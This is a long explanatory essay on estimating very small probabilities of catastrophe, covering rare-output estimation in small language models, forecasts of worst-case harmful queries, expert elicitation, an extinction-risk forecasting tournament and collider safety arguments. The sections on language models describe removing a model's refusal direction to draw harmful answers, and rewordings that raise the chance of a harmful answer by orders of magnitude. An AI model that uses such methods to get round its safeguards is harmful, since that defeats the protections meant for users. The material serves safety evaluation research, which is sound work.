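Suppose researchers build a simulated power grid to test a guardrail's world model. If the grid can black out in only one way, a method that finds the most common failure and misses all others will look perfect. The grid therefore needs several possible causes of blackouts, such as overloaded lines, storms and faulty software updates.

The world model's training data should omit at least one mechanism of harm, because the harms that most worry designers of guardrails have never happened. The omitted mechanism must also noticeably affect the probability of harm. If faulty updates cause only 1% of blackouts, a world model trained without examples of them will give an estimate that is only 1% too low. The test should therefore include some actions for which a faulty update is the main danger.

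The true probabilities should also span many orders of magnitude. If they all lay between one in a million and three in a million, a method that always answered "two in a million" would be accurate to within a factor of two without having learned anything.

### A token that appears once in a billion inputs

Most of the experiments so far study language models, which read and write text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). To choose the next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a particular token would get the highest score on random inputs. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of input, such as Spanish text or Python code. They drew the tokens from each source independently of one another, so the inputs were mostly gibberish.

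Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They chose up to 256 tokens per source with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would almost never produce the chosen token. They developed the methods on four of the sources and finalized them before testing them on the other four.

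Two methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for the search. The simpler one treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

A third method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), estimates the probability without having to find any such input. It records the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network, just before the model scores the tokens. QLD splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. If the token requires two unusual parts, each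 occurring once in 10,000 inputs, QLD can arrive at an estimate of one in 100 million even if no recorded activation contains both.

That answer is right only if the two parts are independent, an assumption that often fails in fault trees. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its performance improved for a while and then levelled off below that of the search methods. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its performance.

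They scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*, a proper scoring rule. With *q* as the truth and *p* as the estimate, the penalty is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1.

The penalty depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so an estimate ten times too high gets the same penalty whether the truth is one in a billion or one in 100,000. On the four-layer model, the random walk did best, with an average penalty of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for giving the same answer for every token. An estimate gets a penalty of 1.48 if it is about four times too low or eleven times too high. The random walk's estimates were therefore informative, though not very precise, for probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

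### Scoring without using the answers

Those scores overstate the methods' accuracy because the estimates were adjusted using true probabilities. The search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, for which the penalty is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each raw estimate *x* with *ax*<sup>*c*</sup> + *b*, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each method and source to minimize the penalty. When they scored one token, they fitted *a*, *b* and *c* to the true probabilities of all the other tokens.

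Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice, because the method is supposed to estimate them. The correction also hides consistent errors. If every estimate were exactly 1,000 times too high, setting *a* to 0.001 would give the method a perfect score. Wu and Hilton's results are therefore evidence about how well each method distinguishes more likely tokens from rarer ones, but not about whether its raw estimates are right.

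Parulekar and Liu reused the same models, sources and counts but scored the raw estimates. Their penalty is

*q*<sup>α−2</sup> ∫<sub>*q*</sub><sup>*p*</sup> (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)<sup>−α</sup> d*t*.

The integral adds up the error along the way from the truth to the estimate, and gives more weight to the stretch nearest zero. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. The factor in front makes the same ratio cost about the same for common and rare tokens. A larger α makes underestimates more expensive relative to overestimates. With ε at zero, some penalties are:

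| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method's estimates are always 100 times too high, and another's are ten times too high for half the tokens and ten times too low for the rest. With α at 1.5, the second method scores better, with 3.0 against 16 (lower is better). With α at 2, the first scores better, with 3.6 against 4.1, even though its estimates are much further from the truth.

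For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6, which seems too high. With α at 4, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 1/6, but an estimate 1.5 times too low already receives that penalty. A method that always answered "100%" would have an average penalty of 0.17, beating the 0.46 for a method whose estimates were twice the truth for half the tokens and half the truth for the rest. The rule is still proper, since the true probability scores best. But real methods are never exactly right, and this setting could favour one that would make a guardrail block everything.

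### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. It records activations from about 65,000 random inputs and fits a probability distribution to them. Each successive level requires the target token to come closer to having the highest score. At each level, the estimator keeps roughly the best 40% of 2,000 activations, replaces the rest with copies of those, and randomly changes them all. It rejects any change that takes an activation below the current level, and it uses the fitted distribution to keep the activations close to ones that the model might plausibly have. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

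The average penalties were:

| Model | Random-walk search, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 54 | 51 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 47 | 28 | 860 | 4,500 |

The search methods, which had come first in Wu and Hilton's test, now came last. The main reason is probably that estimates of zero now counted against them, though QLD also benefited from a bug fix by Parulekar and Liu.

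The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates are generally closer to the truth, but a few are thousands of times too low, and with α at 2 those few largely determine the average. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer QLD, while splitting would probably be better for deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first, if there is time to run it. It takes 300 to 400 times as long.

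The probabilities treated as true are also somewhat uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its counted probability has a standard error of about 48%. Tokens had to appear at least five times to qualify, so some of the rarest probably qualified by chance, and estimates that look too low for them may be about right. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. In the two larger models, QLD was better for tokens more common than about one in two million.

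The most useful results concern errors that can be detected only by comparing estimates with the true probability. Parulekar and Liu ran the splitting method five times on each of 264 tokens. The five estimates for each token usually agreed closely, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. A user who checked the method by repeating it would have seen consistent estimates, even for some tokens where they were wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

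Those errors came largely from the distribution fitted to the activations. On one difficult source, random strings of hexadecimal characters, a normal distribution made 92% of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. A Student *t* distribution, which has heavier tails, reduced this to 50%, 8% or 0%, depending on how heavy the tails were. Each percentage is based on only 12 tokens, but the differences are large. Parulekar and Liu had chosen their standard setting, the one with 8%, by testing on tokens with probabilities of up to one in 1,000, which take little compute to count. This is a sensible way to choose a setting when the rare probabilities are unknown, but another setting did better on this source.

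### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

A chatbot may pass a test of 1,000 queries and then receive billions after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst query in a large set would be from a much smaller set. They used each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model answers it with a particular harmful output. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some elicitation probability.

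The method uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the small set. For a probability *P*, it calculates −ln(−ln *P*) and fits a straight line to this score against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability by a constant factor. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−6</sup>, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time. The forecast is then 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 queries and about one in 2,400 for 100,000 queries.

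Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any query in a large set. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, all from 2024. In most of the tests, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, so they could calculate its probability exactly from the tested model's token probabilities. They then compared each forecast with the actual highest probability in the large set.

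Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the worst query across all settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Concentrating on the extremes clearly helps, and the remaining errors are mostly overestimates, which is the more cautious direction.

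However, the average error across all settings was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the worst query in a random set depends partly on luck. Larger test sets reduced the average error, from about a factor of 100 with 100 queries to a factor of 22 with 1,000.

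In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether any contained a key piece of dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This task was easier because 100 samples cannot measure a probability below 1%, which left little room for large errors.

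They also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate attacks with a cheap model or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Choosing by the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Answers that a model gives once in 10,000 tries

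When a model rarely gives harmful answers, measuring how often it does so takes many samples. Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They use importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the model being tested. They found that Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave harmful answers to most of their 313 harmful requests.

To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the activations as the model generates text. Over the hundreds of tokens in an answer, small differences between the unsafe version and the original model could multiply into a very large importance-sampling weight. To limit this, they blend the token probabilities of the two and switch back to the original model partway through the answer. After the switch,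 each token is sampled with the probability the original model gives it, so the weight stops changing.

The method was tested on five models of up to about 14 billion parameters, with 10,000 ordinary answers per request as the reference. It came close to the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. It also worked for two milder failings, flattery and made-up facts, in answers to harmless but leading questions.

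The comparison left out every request for which none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. For the model Olmo-3-7B, that was 82% of the requests. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 10,000 shows only that the probability of one is below about three in 10,000. The method still produced estimates below that limit, including one of about one in 200 billion for the model Phi-4, but the experiment could not show whether they were right.

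Angell and colleagues then asked another AI model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, producing 7,725 queries. The rewordings were not meant as attacks, but they often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Ordinary sampling supported the general finding. Within 100 tries per query, the model gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

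Finally, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to a test set and used it to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the two sets were very similar. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of them landed in the test set was only about one in 7,500. Almost all the "unseen" queries were therefore new wordings of requests that the researchers had already measured. The predictions also used the spread of risks in the test set directly, without extrapolating beyond it, so this was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves.

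### Outside the test world

All these experiments test an estimator on a fixed model with a fixed source of queries. Within those limits, they are better evidence than most other checks of very small probabilities, because they can show how wrong an estimate is. It is less clear how far the results apply to larger models. Parulekar and Liu used models with at most four layers, and they say nobody has tested whether their method's errors are similar in models of modern scale.

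A change in the queries is a bigger problem. In the xenophobia example, an estimate that was right for the original wording would have been about two million times too low for one of the rewordings. Nobody in that experiment was trying to get round the model's safeguards, as real attackers do. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study users who adapt or any other change in the mix of queries.

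Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter. If every input is at least a millionth as likely in the test as in real use, the failure rate in real use is at most a million times the test rate. But to show with this method that the real rate is below one in a million, the test rate would have to be below one in a trillion, about 1,000 times lower than the smallest probability Wu and Hilton could measure by counting.

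An attacker can make this far worse by sending the same successful input every time. If the test distribution consists of 20 tokens drawn uniformly from the small models' vocabulary of 48,262, any particular input has a probability of about one in 10<sup>94</sup>. Ruling out a single bad input would require an estimate below that. No search could support an estimate that low, which is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD that use the model's internals. Their example is a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a probability of about one in 10<sup>77</sup> that any given input will produce it. This is a sensible estimate, but it doesn't prove that no such input exists.

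The experiments also define failure by the model's output, such as a token, a sentence or an answer that another AI model classifies as harmful. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who reads the answer, what they do with it and what other obstacles they face. This difference matters even more for a guardrail, because an estimator could recover the world model's exact probability of a blackout when the probability for the real grid is 1,000 times higher.

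To test the world model, researchers would have to train it on records from a simulated world and compare its predictions with that world's known probabilities, including those of mechanisms missing from the records. None of these language model experiments does this, because each estimator has access to the system whose failures it estimates.

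## Comparing and scoring expert estimates

Analysts can't run a new technology through billions of trials, so they often ask experts how likely a disaster is. They can test these experts by asking them questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used procedure for this, the *classical model*. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

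### Cooke's classical model

Besides the questions that the analyst cares about, each expert answers ten or so *seed questions* from the same field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.) For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

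The three values create four intervals, with probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After *N* questions, the analyst finds the share *s* of true answers that fell in each interval and calculates

2*N* Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, defines an expert's accuracy score as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The score comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who answered ten questions each:

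| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were much too narrow, since six of the ten true answers fell outside them.

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles this score. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoff wherever it gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the seed questions.

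In practice, accuracy affects an expert's weight far more than information does, because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by several orders of magnitude. Expert A would get about 230 times Expert B's weight even if B's information score were twice as high.

The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their ranges instead would be a serious mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

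### Do the weights help?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts had an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual significance level.

Researchers randomly reshuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to test whether the differences between experts were just luck. By luck alone, the real panel's average accuracy should have been higher than that of 95% of the reshuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

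A fair test of the weights requires questions that were not used to set them. The events the experts were hired to predict rarely provide such questions, so researchers use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. When a study had ten seed questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using eight, scored the panel on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible splits. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

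The weighted panels did better than equal weights because they were more informative, but they were less accurate. Their average accuracy score on the withheld questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Giving up some accuracy for informativeness is worthwhile for someone who wants a useful range for next year's salmonella cases. It is less clearly worthwhile for someone worried about extreme outcomes, who has more to lose from a range that is too narrow.

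Earlier tests gave mixed results. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the method does on new questions by withholding one seed question at a time in 14 studies. The weighted panel did better in only nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe two later analyses by Lin and Cheng that used the same approach. One analysis of 28 studies found a significant advantage for weighting, but another of 40 studies found none.

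Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by withholding one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin then lands heads and tails equally often. The experts should get equal weight, for a combined forecast of 50%. If the tester withholds one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast for the withheld tail falls to 32%. If the tester withholds a head instead, the forecast for that head also falls to 32%.

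The bias is real, which is a good reason to prefer tests that withhold several questions at once. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke split the questions of 13 studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The two comparisons from each study used the same experts, so this is weaker evidence than 26 separate studies would be. The later result of 42 out of 49 is more convincing.

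Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued more generally against weighting because it is hard to construct a valid measure of expertise. Cooke replied, under the same title, that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Those data rebut their argument for questions similar to the seed questions, but the argument is much harder to dismiss for catastrophes.

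### Why seed questions don't test the tails

Suppose two experts both give a median sea-level rise of 50 cm and a 95% value of 100 cm. One has a normal distribution in mind, and the other a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. The first expert's probability of a rise above 200 cm is about four in ten million, and the second's is about one in 350. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 7,000, but the classical model would give both experts the same score because it uses only their 5%, 50% and 95% values, which are identical.

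The method also has to fill in the distribution beyond those values. It spreads the last 5% evenly over a range that ends beyond the most extreme value anyone on the panel gave, typically by 10% of the panel's whole range. The combined distribution therefore assigns zero probability to anything further out. This does little harm if the analyst only wants a 90% range, but it makes the result useless for estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

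Asking experts for more extreme values would not help much. The 49 studies contain 6,761 forecasts with known answers. Suppose, for each forecast, the expert had also given a value with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded. We would expect 0.007 true answers above those values if the experts were right, and about seven if the real chance was one in 1,000. We might detect a thousandfold error from all the forecasts together, but we could not tell which experts were making it, because each answered at most 21 questions.

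### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 experts, mostly in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

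These were the median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |

"Extinction" included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a "catastrophe" had to kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. For events caused by AI, the experts are AI specialists.

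Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that the two groups agreed on many of the short-term questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-term risks those questions were meant to predict. This may be one reason their views did not change. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, seeing those events happen gives neither a reason to change its mind about 2100.

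Besides expertise, the groups differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. We can't tell from the tournament whether those experts joined the movement because they understood the danger or picked up the high estimates from each other.

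### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a follow-up survey of the public, the organisers asked some people for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers were 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. Their medians were one in 15 million for extinction and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

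For extinction from any cause, changing the format lowered the answer by a factor of 750,000. Neither format is clearly better. People asked for a percentage may think 1% is the smallest sensible answer, while a list of tiny odds may suggest that the researcher expects a tiny number. The respondents were not the tournament's forecasters, who have more practice and may give steadier answers. But we can learn very little about the risk from an estimate that depends this much on the format.

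Morris explains that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then overestimate their probability. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether those answers are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. This test would be much more relevant than seed questions, but a forecaster who does well in a simulation may still leave out the most important dangers in the real world.

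### Scoring the near-term questions

The tournament also included questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

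Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four outcomes mostly reflect one fact, that AI improved faster than expected, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It also concerns only the speed of AI progress, and a group that predicts this well could still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

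The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so predicting no change was a good strategy. Predicting no extinction each year would also score perfectly until an extinction happened.

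The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short term gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so we can't use these scores to choose between the 3% and the 0.38%. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, but short-term accuracy may turn out to be little help in judging estimates of extinction risk, however many questions are answered.

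### Expert numbers in AI risk models

Some researchers ask about the steps that lead to a catastrophe instead of the probability of the whole event. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. Nine security experts estimated the inputs for one of these models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small company. A typical question was how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete one step of the attack with help from an AI model that could solve hacking exercises up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons while superforecasters moderated, and then answered again.

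This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, so SaferAI also tried using language models as the experts. The language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage caused were more conservative. This shows that a language model can imitate a panel fairly well, but both could still be wrong, and SaferAI had not yet compared its risk models with real incidents.

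Critics doubt that the detailed questions help. An expert who has used an AI model knows much more about it than how it scored on some exercises, and might do better by estimating the total damage directly. Experts may also agree on every small question and still disagree about the total, because they disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers decided for them. For example, a profitable kind of attack will draw more attackers, and heavy losses will make companies improve their defences, but SaferAI's calculation treats its inputs as independent and the defences as fixed.

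SaferAI replies that experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack, and that detailed questions show where the risk comes from. Both arguments are reasonable, and SaferAI hopes to try both approaches and compare them. In the detailed approach, shared errors can multiply. If an attack has five steps and the experts overestimate the chance of each by a factor of 1.5, the estimate for the whole attack is about 7.6 times too high, even though each answer looks nearly right.

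Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, recommend structured questioning of experts that includes calibration. Seed questions about past attacks could provide some of that calibration, because many steps of a cyberattack happen often enough for their successes and failures to be counted.

Some expert panels on AI catastrophe don't estimate its probability. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures for reducing the probability of a catastrophe. They thought the desirability and feasibility of most were uncertain, and preferred voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing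 risks. These opinions about policies shouldn't be cited as an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions cheaply and without fatigue, so its answers would be easy to check for consistency. But there is very little evidence about how well AI forecasters handle very low probabilities. Recent work mostly concerns ordinary probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), for example, studies how language models judge everyday situations. It varies whether new information is stated as fact or as hearsay, and whether the model must give one percentage or five weighted estimates.

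Tests like these can show whether an AI model's answer depends on the wording of the question, as the public's estimates of extinction risk did. Researchers would need a simulated world with known probabilities to test accuracy on one-in-a-million events, just as they would for human forecasters. Asking several AI models is a poor substitute for asking independent experts, because the models have learned from much of the same text.

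### What agreement is worth

Experts who have never met may still have read the same papers and use the same model. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give an example from a 2018 ice sheet study in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. On one question, the true answer was at or above the 95% value of 18 of the 20 experts. If the experts had been well calibrated and independent, only one, on average, should have been that far off.

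This was one of the panel's worst questions, but the pattern held across the panel's questions. Nane and Cooke looked at where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution. The question explained 55% of the variation, and the expert only 2%. If 20 experts were independent and calibrated, the question would explain about 5%. So when these experts were wrong, they tended to be wrong in the same direction, and giving more weight to the best of them could not correct the shared error.

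A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the ice-sheet figures suggest, 20 experts are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two. Agreement is stronger evidence if the experts reached the same answer by different methods.

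Disagreement is easier to interpret because it sets a lower limit on the error. If one estimate is *k* times another, at least one must be wrong by a factor of √*k* or more. The Shuttle's engineers and managers differed by a factor of 1,000, so at least one group was wrong by a factor of about 32 or more. The two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of eight on extinction caused by AI, so at least one median is wrong by a factor of about 2.8 or more, and both could be wrong by much more.

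How an analyst combines experts' estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million and a tenth expert puts it at one in 100. The median is one in a million, but the average is about one in 1,000. The tenth expert may have made a mistake, or may have thought of a route to disaster that the others missed. To find out which, the analyst has to ask the experts for their reasons.

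## Arguing for a bound when the event has never happened

Some feared catastrophes have no accident record and no parts that anyone can test, and experts can only guess at their probability. The only option left is to argue from known facts that the probability must be below some limit. Physicists have done this most thoroughly for particle colliders.

### Collisions that nature has already run

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York started running, journalists asked whether it could destroy the Earth. Four physicists answered in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which considers three possible disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might create a *strangelet*, a clump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which could turn every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter. Or it might set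 off *vacuum decay*, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The physicists saw no reason for delay. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they considered a strangelet disaster "firmly excluded" by theory and thought observations could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

The observations concern cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) made the same argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The LHC was designed for collisions of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and the most energetic cosmic rays exceed 100 TeV. Unlike a fault tree, this argument can cover dangers that nobody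 has thought of, because cosmic rays have presumably already produced anything the LHC might produce, and the Earth, Moon and Sun still exist.

This argument works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, but their products differ in speed. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving in the ray's direction. A 14 TeV black hole made this way would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so a few black holes might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

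### Closing the gap for slow black holes

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap. Standard theory predicts that such a tiny black hole would evaporate by *Hawking radiation* in roughly 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, so they assumed the theory was wrong and asked what else would protect the Earth.

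If the black holes were stable and kept an electric charge, ordinary matter would slow them down. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence of safety. The argument is harder to make for neutral black holes, because fast ones would pass through the Earth and the Sun.

Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. The LHC can make black holes only if gravity is far stronger at very short distances than at everyday ones, as some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. The further this extra strength reaches, the faster a black hole grows. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to threaten the Earth. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed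 white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them, but astronomers see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Either limit, but not both, could be wrong by a factor of ten without opening a gap. Giddings and Mangano also made the worst-case assumption at each uncertain step, taking the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

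CERN took several attempts to reach the cosmic-ray argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, but a pioneer of that theory questioned the theory a year later. The 2008 safety report relied on cosmic rays, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that it went further than the paper behind it, by Giddings and Mangano. The paper found no risk "of any significance", while the report found "no conceivable danger".

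John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Readers can reasonably suspect bias when a conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing. But the last argument is better than the ones it replaced, because it still works if Hawking radiation doesn't exist.

### What a flaw would add

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the LHC. The formula takes the risk calculated in a safety argument and adds the risk that comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. In their example, this raised a claimed risk of one in a billion to about one in a million.

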